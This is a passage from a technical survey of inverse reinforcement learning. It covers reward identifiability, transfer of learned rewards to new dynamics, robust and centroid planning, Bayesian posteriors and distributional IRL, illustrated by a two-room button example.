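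These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If the real loss exceeds its limit, the method discards the correct reward. The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because nobody can infer them from the behaviour. A constant reward also satisfies any limit, so Kim and colleagues need a further rule to select a useful reward from the set.

### What a finite number of demonstrations gives

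With limited data, the observer can only estimate the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how quickly the estimates improve for soft-optimal policies, a fixed number of steps and a reward that is a weighted sum of $m$ known features. They measure imitation by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's. When the dynamics are deterministic and some choice of weights reproduces the expert, this divergence averages about $m/(2n)$ after a large number $n$ of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

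Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the reward weights also falls as $1/n$ when the error in each direction is weighted by the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move that way. Errors that barely affect the fit therefore count for little. They also prove that, for this weighted error, no method can do better than $1/n$ by more than a constant factor.

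The two problems can differ a lot when error is measured in ordinary units. Suppose each demonstration starts in a hall, and the expert sometimes enters a side room, where one of two buttons gives 1 more unit of reward than the other. If it doesn't enter, it makes no further choice. The observer estimates two weights, one for entering and one for the better button. After 10,000 demonstrations, the expected divergence is about 0.0001 whether the expert enters the side room 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The typical error in the estimated difference between the buttons is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. The larger error barely affects the imitator's performance, because the imitator rarely enters the room either, but someone who wants to know what the expert likes in that room has learned much less than in the first case.

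The theory also covers the log-policy reward. If the candidate rewards are the log-probabilities of a class of policies, then IRL and fitting the policy directly are the same optimisation problem, even on finite data. Learning a reward gives a statistical advantage only if the restrictions on the reward correctly describe the expert in a way that would be hard to write into a policy. If no candidate reproduces the expert, the divergence falls only to the level the best candidate achieves.

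Estimation is harder when the dynamics are random, because maximum likelihood and the usual feature-matching method then give different answers on finite data. Maximum likelihood may need fewer demonstrations, but its objective can have several local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not settle whether any method is both efficient with data and practical to compute.

The guarantee for the weights assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction. Along a direction with zero curvature, the weights can change without changing the policy, as happens along the rows of the two-room table when all four rewards are free. The $1/n$ rate then applies only to the remaining directions, and more demonstrations from the same two rooms do not reduce the uncertainty about $d$.

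## When a learned reward works in a new environment

Suppose someone learns the log-policy reward in the original two rooms and then uses it in the swapped rooms, where button a moves the agent and button b keeps it where it is. The reward is still −0.474 for pressing b in the left room or a in the right room, and −0.974 for the other two presses. An agent in the left room can now stay there by pressing b forever, getting −0.474 at every step. In the right room, it gets −0.474 for pressing a, which moves it to the left room. No policy scores higher under the learned reward, so the agent ends up staying in the left room. Under the room reward, it earns 0 if it starts in the left room and 1 if it starts in the right room, while the best policy earns 1 and 2 respectively.

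Adding an entropy bonus does not help, because an agent that plans with the log-policy reward and the bonus copies the old policy in any environment. The expert's action probabilities add up to 1 in each state, so the soft value under this reward is 0 in every state, whatever the buttons do. The soft-optimal agent therefore presses each button exactly as often as the expert did in the original rooms. It goes left 62.2% of the time, while an expert with the room reward would go right 62.2% of the time.

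### Why shaping breaks under new dynamics

The log-policy reward is the room reward plus potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged as long as its terms cancel along a trajectory. Fu and colleagues explain why they stop cancelling. With deterministic dynamics, the shaped reward for a state and action is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(T(s,a))-\Phi(s)$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action led to during training. For button a in the left room, the shaping term is 0.5 × 1.948 − 1.948 = −0.974, because that button used to lead back to the left room. After the swap it leads right, so the correct term is 0.5 × 2.948 − 1.948 = −0.474. The learned score stays at −0.974.

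The same shaped reward would adapt to the new layout if it were defined on transitions. It would be −0.474 for any step that ends in the right room and −0.974 for any step that ends in the left room, so an agent that maximises it would head right under both layouts. But the demonstrations give no reason to prefer this version. Each button always has the same destination in the original rooms, so we cannot tell from the data whether the expert prefers the button or the place it leads to.

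### Rewards that depend only on the state

AIRL's split network resolves this by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state. Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* from a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics link all states, in the sense described earlier. Under these assumptions, any state-only reward that gives the right soft-optimal policy in the training environment is disentangled from all dynamics.

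The proof is short. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by a shaping term, so for some function $f$,

$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')]-f(s)\quad\text{for every action}$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so every action in a state must lead to the same average $f$. With deterministic dynamics, all states the agent can reach from $s$ in one step must have equal $f$, and the links extend this equality to the whole environment. So $f$ is constant, and the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant.

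Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is right for rewards on states and actions, because when all actions lead to the same next state, an agent chooses by immediate reward alone, and any difference in reward between actions would change its behaviour. The claim is too strong for rewards that may also depend on the next state, since the transition version of the shaped reward works under any dynamics with the same discount and is not state-only.

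In the 2017 experiments, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, and this reward produced an optimal policy under new dynamics. The version whose reward also depended on actions recovered a shaped advantage, which did only slightly better than random behaviour under the new dynamics. In a small maze, the experimenters moved the wall so the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only the state-only version reached the goal consistently, because the alternatives rewarded the old path, which the wall now blocked.

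The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which was trained to run forwards before its two front legs were shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130 on average over five runs, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward and −59 for one that reused GAIL's policy. The state-only reward clearly outperformed the alternatives, but it recovered less than half the score achieved with the true reward. The restriction also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840.

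Cao and colleagues made the linking condition more precise, but later work disputed it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes theoretical cases where the condition holds but AIRL fails to recover the reward. The proposed replacement is $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|\mathcal S|-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. Under this condition, any function of the state whose expected value after one step equals its current value in every state must be constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses random matrix theory to argue that the rank condition holds naturally when the number of states is very large.

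Real environments are not random matrices, however. If $P$ describes the movements that a single policy produces, the rank condition is not enough by itself. The commuter who alternates between home and work satisfies it, but no record of their choices shows which place they prefer. A reward learned from those choices could fail once the commuter can stay at home.

### Several experts

Without a state-only assumption, the observer can watch experts who share a reward in different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition of Cao and colleagues into one that a computer can check. For each action $a$, write $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for the transition matrices of the two environments. Two soft-optimal experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

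$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

The original and swapped rooms give a 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3, which meets the condition.

Transfer requires less than this. Rolland and colleagues find that every reward that fits two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment exactly when demonstrations from that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In that case, all the remaining candidates already lead to the same behavior there. Otherwise, at least one reward that fits both experts gives a suboptimal policy there.

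The difference matters when part of the state changes by itself, like the weather. Suppose the two rooms have a lamp that switches on and off regardless of what the agent does, and the expert gets an extra reward of 5 whenever it is on. The expert's choices don't affect this bonus, so they don't reveal it. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of experts is not enough to identify the reward in such environments. Not knowing the bonus does no harm as long as the lamp keeps running by itself, but in a new building with a light switch, an agent without the bonus would have no reason to turn the lamp on.

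In their simulations of a grid with 100 cells, two experts facing different amounts of random movement were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. With an added wind that blew the agent off course, the reward was no longer identifiable. But a reward learned from four experts acting under different wind patterns still gave the optimal policy under any other pattern, and adding more experts did not improve the result.

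The researchers also tested an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, identifying the reward requires a rank of 799, but observing two firms with different volatilities gave a rank of only 552. The learned reward could still predict the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6, although the observed volatilities were 0.02 and 0.04. When the researchers restricted the reward to three known features (sales, capital and investment), the data determined its weights exactly.

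A reward learned from experts with two different discount factors in the same environment also transfers to any third discount factor there if at least one action commutes with every other action, meaning that the order in which the agent takes the two actions does not affect the result. An action that changes nothing, such as button a in the original rooms, always meets this condition.

### How different two environments are

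A rank condition is exact, but real demonstrations only show that an expert is close to optimal under some candidate reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example equivalent to two rooms with buttons that have little or no effect on where the agent goes. The discount is 0.9, and the right room has a reward of 1. In one environment, the agent ends up in the left room with probability 0.75 whichever button it presses. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that pressing button a in the left room raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

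The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$, so knowing both experts' policies exactly would identify the reward. Suppose the algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed. The expert in the first environment presses at random, which is optimal under any reward that ignores the buttons. The expert in the second also presses almost at random, and its loss under the reversed reward approaches zero as $\beta$ does. Both experts therefore look nearly optimal under the reversed reward. In a third environment, where the agent's choices do affect which room it is in, the policy for the reversed reward scores about 4.81 below the optimal policy under the true reward.

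One way to measure how much a second environment helps is to compare the reward changes that are undetectable from behavior in each environment. These changes, called shaping terms, form a subspace of the space of all rewards. Adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in every environment, so any two of these subspaces share that direction. The *second principal angle* is the smallest angle between the two subspaces after that shared direction is removed. If it is small, some harmful change to the reward is almost undetectable in both environments.

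The two rooms make this concrete. Suppose the wiring is faulty, so that each button does the other's job with probability $q$. The original layout has $q=0$ and the swapped one $q=1$. The second principal angle between those two is 53 degrees, and between the original and a layout with $q=0.1$ it is 4.8 degrees. The main theorem states that if each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the policy that the reward gives in any new dynamics is within

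$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward. Here $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the environments and the candidate rewards. With the same constants, replacing the swapped layout by the one with $q=0.1$ makes the bound about 116 times larger.

The constants can make the guarantee very weak. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound includes a factor of $e^{2R/(\tau(1-\gamma))}$, where $R$ is the largest reward, $\tau$ is the entropy weight and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $R = \tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the bound covers the worst case and may be loose. In their test, two experts moved through a grid with wind from different directions. Rewards learned under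 stronger wind, where the angle was larger, transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged actions.

They also prove a guarantee for a single expert, which applies when the new dynamics are close to the old ones, meaning that the largest principal angle is small. For example, an agent that maximises the log-policy reward without an entropy bonus always presses the expert's favourite button, which is the best policy when $q$ is below 0.5 and the worst when $q$ is above 0.5. With an entropy bonus, the agent's policy is slightly off even for small changes in the dynamics. At $q=0.1$, an expert with the room reward would press its favourite button 59.9% of the time, but the agent with the log-policy reward still presses it 62.2% of the time.

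### Negative results for a single environment

Skalse and Abate reach pessimistic conclusions about transferring a learned reward to an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, so transitions that are impossible in the original environment can have any reward. Suppose the reward is minus a million for pressing button a in the left room and arriving in the right room. Once the buttons are swapped, every such press causes that transition, and an agent in the left room would never leave.

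A learned reward can fail under a new discount factor even if the buttons stay the same. Shaping cancels only at the discount $\gamma$ that the observer used. At any other discount $\gamma'$, a term $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$ remains, and it can outweigh the true reward because the potential $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. For example, consider a reward of 0 for staying left, 4 for moving right, −3 for staying right and −7 for moving left. At a discount of 0.5, this reward reproduces the expert's 62.2% exactly. At 0.6, the best policy under it always heads left. Starting from the left room, that policy earns 0 under the room reward, while the maximum is 1.5.

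These results are consistent with the guarantees above because they concern every reward that fits one expert, with no limits on size or form. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state rules out the example with −7, and so does observing a second expert in the swapped rooms. The guarantee for nearby dynamics assumes a limit on how far apart two candidate rewards can be, and its error grows with the square of that limit. These guarantees don't apply when there is only one expert and no reason to restrict the reward.

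### Choosing one reward anyway

An observer in that position may still have to act, and most algorithms pick one reward that fits the demonstrations and plan as though it were the true one. In the swapped rooms, the outcome then depends on $d$, which the demonstrations left open. If staying left had a reward of 0 in the original rooms, staying left for good now has a return of $1-d$ and moving right for good has a return of $d$. The agent therefore moves right if the chosen reward has $d$ above 0.5 and stays left if $d$ is below 0.5.

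Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose planning for the worst case. The user first states what the reward is for, along with a loss that measures failure at that task. For planning in new dynamics, the loss is regret. The method then chooses the policy whose largest loss, over all the rewards that fit, is as small as possible:

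$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big(\text{regret of }\pi\text{ under }r\text{ in the new environment}\big)$$

They call the value of this expression the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. A large value means the user should collect more data before deploying anything. If the task is to output a reward, the choice that minimises the worst-case error is the centre of the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, under the chosen measure of distance. This central reward might not itself fit the demonstrations.

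If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli assume, $d$ must be between −1/3 and 1 in the two rooms. An agent that starts on the left and stays there could lose up to 1, and one that moves right for good could lose up to 1.67. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss stays left with probability 0.625 and otherwise goes right, which limits its loss to 0.625. The demonstrations from the original rooms therefore give little information about what to do in the swapped ones. If rewards can instead lie between −1 and 1, the probability of staying left drops to 0.56 and the possible loss rises to 1.31.

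The same two researchers raise this objection to worst-case methods, and add that the resulting policies can be overly cautious and hard to compute. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead minimise the average regret over the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 in this average makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has observed the expert. They therefore limit the values and advantages that a reward produces, so that every policy gets the same weight in the training environment, though the weights may be unequal in the new one.

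Their central finding is that planning with a single reward, the average (or *centroid*) of all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, gives the same policy as minimising the average regret. For a soft-optimal expert, every fitting reward is the log-policy reward plus shaping terms in some function $V$. The limits are the same for $V$ and $-V$, so these terms average to zero and the centroid is the log-policy reward. Planning with it keeps the agent in the left room. For an optimal expert, the centroid in each state the expert visits is 1 for the action the expert takes and 0 for the other actions. This centroid fails in the swapped rooms in the same way.

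| How the observer chooses, starting from the left room | Behaviour in the swapped rooms | Room reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a state-only reward | Goes right and stays | 1 |
| Average over fitting rewards | Stays left | 0 |
| Worst case, rewards from 0 to 1 | Stays left with probability 0.625, otherwise goes right for good | 0.375 |
| Worst case, rewards from −1 to 1 | Stays left with probability 0.56, otherwise goes right for good | 0.44 |

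Estimating the centroid takes only counts of the expert's actions, without a model of the environment. In the training environment, an optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward. In the simulations, an agent with the centroid as its reward moved on a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions had reversed direction but the action for staying put had not. As Lazzati and Metelli expected, it behaved much like a policy designed to repeat the expert's actions as often as possible in the new grid. Whether repeating the actions is a good idea depends on why the expert chose them. If the expert walked to a cell and stopped there, a patient agent will do the same, because the action for staying put still works. But if the expert kept moving to get somewhere, pressing the same arrows takes the agent the wrong way.

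### Errors that carry over from the old environment

Even after an assumption singles out one reward, the observer must estimate it from finite data, and errors made in the old environment affect the plan in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit this effect. In its setting, the observer has recorded transitions from both environments but expert behaviour only from the old one. The environments may differ in their dynamics, discount factor and entropy weight.

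The obvious method is step-by-step: estimate the reward in the old environment, then treat it as known when planning in the new one. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so that the estimate of the old environment's values can adjust to what matters in the new one. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, but not with finite data. Near the correct solution, an error of 0.01 in the old environment's value equation affects the new plan in proportion to 0.01 under the step-by-step method, but in proportion to its square, 0.0001, under the joint method. Both methods still have other errors, including those from estimating the dynamics.

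This advantage requires the old data to cover the situations that the new policy will encounter. Hao and colleagues report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Their approach does not address the ambiguity of the reward, because the user has to specify the average reward of a reference policy in each state. If the user assumes that random presses earn an average reward of 0 in both rooms, the result is again the log-policy reward, and both methods keep the agent on the left in the swapped rooms.

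### Choosing where to watch the expert

When demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to alter, the observer can choose the conditions under which the expert acts. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's friction or weight, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing these conditions from a fixed list of dynamics. They assume that the expert is soft-optimal with a known entropy weight, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

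Some dynamics reveal more about the reward than others. Villin and colleagues measure this by how strongly the expert's policy would react to a small change in each direction of the reward weights. The algorithm has two phases:

1. Request demonstrations from each of the available dynamics in turn, until the estimated reward is accurate enough to guide the next choice.
2. Request the next demonstrations in the dynamics that would add the most information where the existing data are weakest, update the estimate and repeat.

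In the two-room example, $d$ is the only unknown left after the observer has watched the expert in the original rooms. If each button does the other's job with probability $q$, increasing $d$ by 1 shifts the log-odds of the expert's choices by $q$. The information each press gives about $d$ grows with the square of this shift. To estimate $d$ equally well, the observer therefore needs about 100 times as many presses at $q=0.1$ as at $q=1$, where the buttons are fully swapped.

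Villin and colleagues prove that, after $n$ rounds, the worst regret over the listed dynamics falls in proportion to $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, and that this rate does not depend on the number of listed dynamics. For dynamics outside the list, some error may remain regardless of the amount of data, because none of the listed dynamics reveals the relevant part of the reward. In their experiments, the method transferred as well as the alternatives with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The alternatives included an earlier method by Buening and colleagues, which also designs environments for the expert but has no such regret guarantee.

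All methods that use several environments assume that the expert understands each one. Suppose the expert has not noticed the swap and keeps pressing the old buttons 62.2% of the time. The log-policy reward is then the only reward, up to a constant, that fits its behaviour in both layouts. An observer who trusts the theorem would conclude that the expert cares about the buttons themselves, when it wants to be in the right room and is wrong about how to get there.

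## Learning a distribution of rewards instead of one number

The learned rewards described so far assign one number to each state and action, or to each transition. Some methods learn a distribution instead, but researchers use "distributional" for three different things. The first is a *posterior*, a distribution over candidate reward functions that describes what the observer knows. In the two-room example, the observer may be unsure whether the right room gives a reward of 0.5 or 1.5 per step. The second is a *reward distribution*, where the reward itself is random. For example, the right room might give 0 or 2 with equal probability at every step, and its reward would stay random however much the observer learned. The third is the distribution of returns. Returns vary even when the rooms give exactly 0 and 1, because an expert who goes right 62.2% of the time spends longer in the right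 room on some trajectories than on others.

### A posterior over reward functions

Bayesian IRL starts with a *prior*, a distribution that states how plausible each reward function is before anyone has seen the expert. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with the assumption that the expert makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With $Q^*$ for the optimal Q-values under a candidate reward $R$, the posterior is

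$$P(R\mid D)\ \propto\ P(R)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\alpha$ says how reliably the expert picks good actions. The denominator changes with the candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as a constant when they write down the posterior, which would favour rewards that are simply large everywhere. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out in full, as above.

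The observer encodes outside knowledge in the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Laplacian prior when most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta prior when a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. They also show that if the expert is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's maximum-margin algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the λ in that algorithm acts as a prior.

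The posterior usually can't be written down exactly, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes a move from one reward function to a neighbouring one, updates the policy if it is no longer optimal under the new reward, and accepts the move with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities. After enough moves, the reward functions it has visited are a representative sample from the posterior.

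Bajgar and colleagues point out that the posterior can be wide because there are too few demonstrations or because the reward remains ambiguous even with unlimited data. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the room, the posterior standard deviation of the gap between the rooms' rewards is about 0.4 after 100 button presses by the 62.2% expert and about 0.04 after 10,000. If the reward can also depend on the button, and each of the four rewards has a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then the reward for staying right minus the reward for staying left has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With unlimited demonstrations, the posterior for this difference still has a standard deviation of 0.45, and its mean is 0.6, while the correct value under the room reward is 1.

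Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected loss, so planning with the average reward is enough, as with Lazzati and Metelli's centroid. The prior is therefore decisive in a new environment. With the standard normal prior, the posterior mean after unlimited data is −0.3 for staying left, 0.1 for moving right, 0.3 for staying right and −0.1 for moving left. An agent that plans with these numbers in the swapped rooms stays in the left room forever.

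As Bajgar and colleagues note, demonstrations from this kind of expert give information only about the average reward, so the posterior is the same whether the right room always gives a reward of 1 or gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. None of the posterior's width therefore describes randomness in the reward itself.

### Whether the posterior can be trusted

PolicyWalk is slow because it repeatedly solves for the optimal policy. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples Q-values and then computes the reward from them. This is much easier than computing Q-values from a reward. Sampling still takes a lot of computation in large problems. The alternative is *variational inference*, which starts with a family of simple distributions and adjusts the parameters to find one close to the posterior.

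Chan and van der Schaar applied this idea to IRL in 2021 with a method called AVRIL. It learns a mean and variance for each reward, but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues explain that this makes the posterior too narrow, because it ignores the uncertainty about which policy is optimal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable when used to decide which demonstrations to request next.

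QVIRL, the method of Bajgar and colleagues, learns a joint distribution over the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. They tested it on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five five-step demonstrations per grid. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's did in 90% of states, ValueWalk's in 89% and AVRIL's in 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, agents that used the posterior mean scored 71 with QVIRL, 75 with ValueWalk and −22 with AVRIL.

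This is a good test of the approximation but a weaker test of the prior, because the experimenters drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution, the same form as the prior. Someone observing real people can't be sure that their rewards have this form, and the part of the width that comes from ambiguity depends entirely on the prior.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained cautious agents that maximise their average return over the worst tenth of rewards in the posterior. For QVIRL, this raised the worst-tenth average only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average over the whole posterior fell from 106 to 90. The caution is a response to the learner's uncertainty about the reward, since the expert in these experiments is indifferent to risk.

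### Distributional IRL

An expert who dislikes risk reveals something about the spread of rewards. Suppose an expert chooses once between two rooms, and the left room always gives a reward of 1. In one case the right room also always gives 1, and in the other it gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The mean is 1 in both cases, so an expert who maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus picks each room half the time in either case. An expert who instead values a room by the average of its worst half of outcomes values the coin toss at 0 and goes left 73.1% of the time, compared with 50% when both rewards are certain.

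*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) introduces DistIRL, a method that gives each state-action pair a reward distribution $q(r\mid s,a)$, for instance a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from a neural network. Returns are then random because both the expert's choices and the rewards are random.

Wu and colleagues compare the returns of the expert and the learner using *first-order stochastic dominance*. A random return $X$ dominates another, $Y$, if for every threshold $z$, $X$ is no more likely than $Y$ to be at or below $z$. Equivalently, everyone who prefers more to less would accept $X$ over $Y$, whatever their attitude to risk. Dominance implies a mean at least as high, but a mean at least as high does not imply dominance. The certain payment of 1 and the coin toss have equal means, yet neither dominates the other, because the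 coin toss is more likely to pay nothing and also more likely to pay 2.

The loss measures how far the expert's returns $Z^E$ are from dominating the learner's returns $Z^\pi$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{FSD}}=\int_0^1\Big[F^{-1}_{Z^\pi}(v)-F^{-1}_{Z^E}(v)\Big]_+dv$$

Here $F^{-1}(v)$ is a *quantile*, the value that a fraction $v$ of the returns fall at or below, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In practice, the program sorts both sets of returns, compares them rank by rank, and averages the amounts by which the learner is ahead, counting zero where the learner is behind. If the expert always goes left and the learner always takes the coin toss, the learner is behind by 1 in the lower half and ahead by 1 in the upper half, so the loss is 0.5, whereas comparing only the means would show no difference.

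Wu and colleagues turn the loss into a likelihood, $p(D\mid r)\propto e^{-\mathcal L_{\text{FSD}}}$, so rewards that cause smaller violations are exponentially more probable. (They call this an energy-based model, after the physics in which low-energy states are the likely ones.) They then choose $q$ to minimise

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\mathcal L_{\text{FSD}}\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_0\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the prior. Each round of the algorithm does the following:

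1. Sample rewards from $q$ along recorded trajectories, once with the expert's actions and once with actions from the current policy, and add them up into returns.
2. Update the *critic*, a network that estimates 200 quantiles of the return for each state and action. For the 5% quantile, an outcome below the estimate counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it, which pulls the estimate to where about 5% of outcomes lie below.
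3. Update the policy so that it favours actions with a high risk measure.
4. Update $q$ to reduce the loss.

The risk measure in step 3 is a weighted average of the quantiles. Wu and colleagues mostly use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\eta$ of outcomes, with $\eta=0.05$. Their original objective would weight exactly those quantiles where the policy is ahead of the expert, but they could not compute this during training, so they used a fixed measure. They prove that one return dominates another if it is at least as good under every such risk measure, but training with a single measure guarantees less.

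### A reward that says nothing about the expert

This method uses $q$ in two ways. In the Bayesian formula, $q$ is a posterior, so its spread should reflect the observer's uncertainty about the reward. But when the program computes returns, it draws a new reward from $q$ at every step, which treats the reward itself as random. A wide $q$ could therefore come from a variable reward or from a lack of evidence.

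The second role also gives the printed loss an unwelcome solution. Suppose $q$ equals the prior everywhere, so that every button in every room pays a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The KL term is then zero. In the two rooms, the return of any policy is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.33, because it adds up the same kind of draw wherever the agent goes. The expert and the learner have identical return distributions, and the dominance loss is zero too. Neither term can be negative, so this reward minimises the sum for every learner. (Episodes of different lengths would break the tie, but the program computes both returns along the same recorded states.)

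This is the distributional version of the reward of zero that troubled Ng and Russell. Wu and colleagues state the problem as a maximum over policies of the minimum over rewards. If that minimum is zero for every policy, only the entropy term is left to maximise, so the exact solution is a policy that chooses actions at random.

The trained policies do not behave that way, so something other than the minimum determines the result. The program takes alternating gradient steps for 5,000 iterations instead of solving for the best reward. It starts from a network whose initial rewards already differ between actions, and the prior term has a weight of only 0.01. Whenever the learner scores higher than the expert, the next step lowers the rewards for the learner's behavior relative to the expert's. Once the learner behaves like the expert, the dominance loss is zero for any $q$, and only the weak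 effect of the prior remains. The paper's convergence theorem guarantees that the gradient shrinks towards zero, which happens at any stationary point, including the uninformative one.

Wu and colleagues describe the output as a distribution compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the family of distributions and the preference for dominance. They do not claim to find the one true reward. The output also depends on the risk measure.

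### Spread and risk aversion look the same

The user chooses the risk measure before training, and the inferred spread of the reward depends on that choice. For a normal reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the worst fraction $\eta$ of outcomes is $\mu-k\sigma$, where $k$ is 0.80 for the worst half and 2.06 for the worst twentieth. A risk-neutral expert has $k=0$. In a single choice, $\mu-k\sigma$ is the only property of the reward that affects behaviour.

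The expert in the earlier example goes left 73.1% of the time. If the observer knows that the left room pays exactly 1, the right room must have $\mu-k\sigma=0$. Many pairs of mean and spread satisfy this equation. Choosing the pair with the smallest KL divergence from a standard normal prior gives the following result.

| Assumed expert | Inferred mean, right room | Inferred standard deviation |
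|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Averages the worst half | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Averages the worst twentieth | 0.90 | 0.44 |

All three rows predict the same behaviour. Suppose the expert actually values a reward by averaging the worst half of its outcomes, and the true reward has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.25. This expert also values that reward at 0. The observer who assumes the right attitude to risk still infers the wrong mean and standard deviation, because the prior gives more weight to smaller values of both. The risk-neutral observer's standard deviation of 1 comes straight from the prior.

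Comparing plans of different lengths can separate $\mu$ from $k\sigma$, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent rewards grows more slowly than its mean, but it can't separate $k$ from $\sigma$. With normal rewards and deterministic dynamics, every fixed plan is worth its mean minus $k$ times its standard deviation, so doubling every standard deviation and halving $k$ changes no choice between such plans in any environment. To learn $k$, the observer would have to see the expert choose between gambles whose payments are already known.

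*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines how far demonstrations from a single environment can determine an expert's attitude to risk, and treats that attitude as only partly identifiable. It also describes earlier work that estimated the attitude and the reward together, for a fixed reward function and experts with a coherent risk metric, a standard mathematical form of risk aversion. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

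### What the experiments found

The first test of DistIRL was a 5 × 5 grid with two goals at equal distances from the start. The top-right goal gave a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1, while the bottom-right goal's reward was reliable. Wu and colleagues trained a risk-averse expert and recorded 10 trajectories, 9 of which went to the reliable goal. DistIRL found both goals and the high variance at the top right from these trajectories. Bayesian IRL estimated the mean rewards reasonably well, apart from a false peak in the lower-left corner, but missed the variance.

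Since the expert and the learner were both risk-averse, the result shows that the method can find a spread of rewards when its assumptions hold. A risk-neutral expert with a lower but certain reward at the top right would also have gone there about one time in ten, so the ten trajectories can be explained without a spread.

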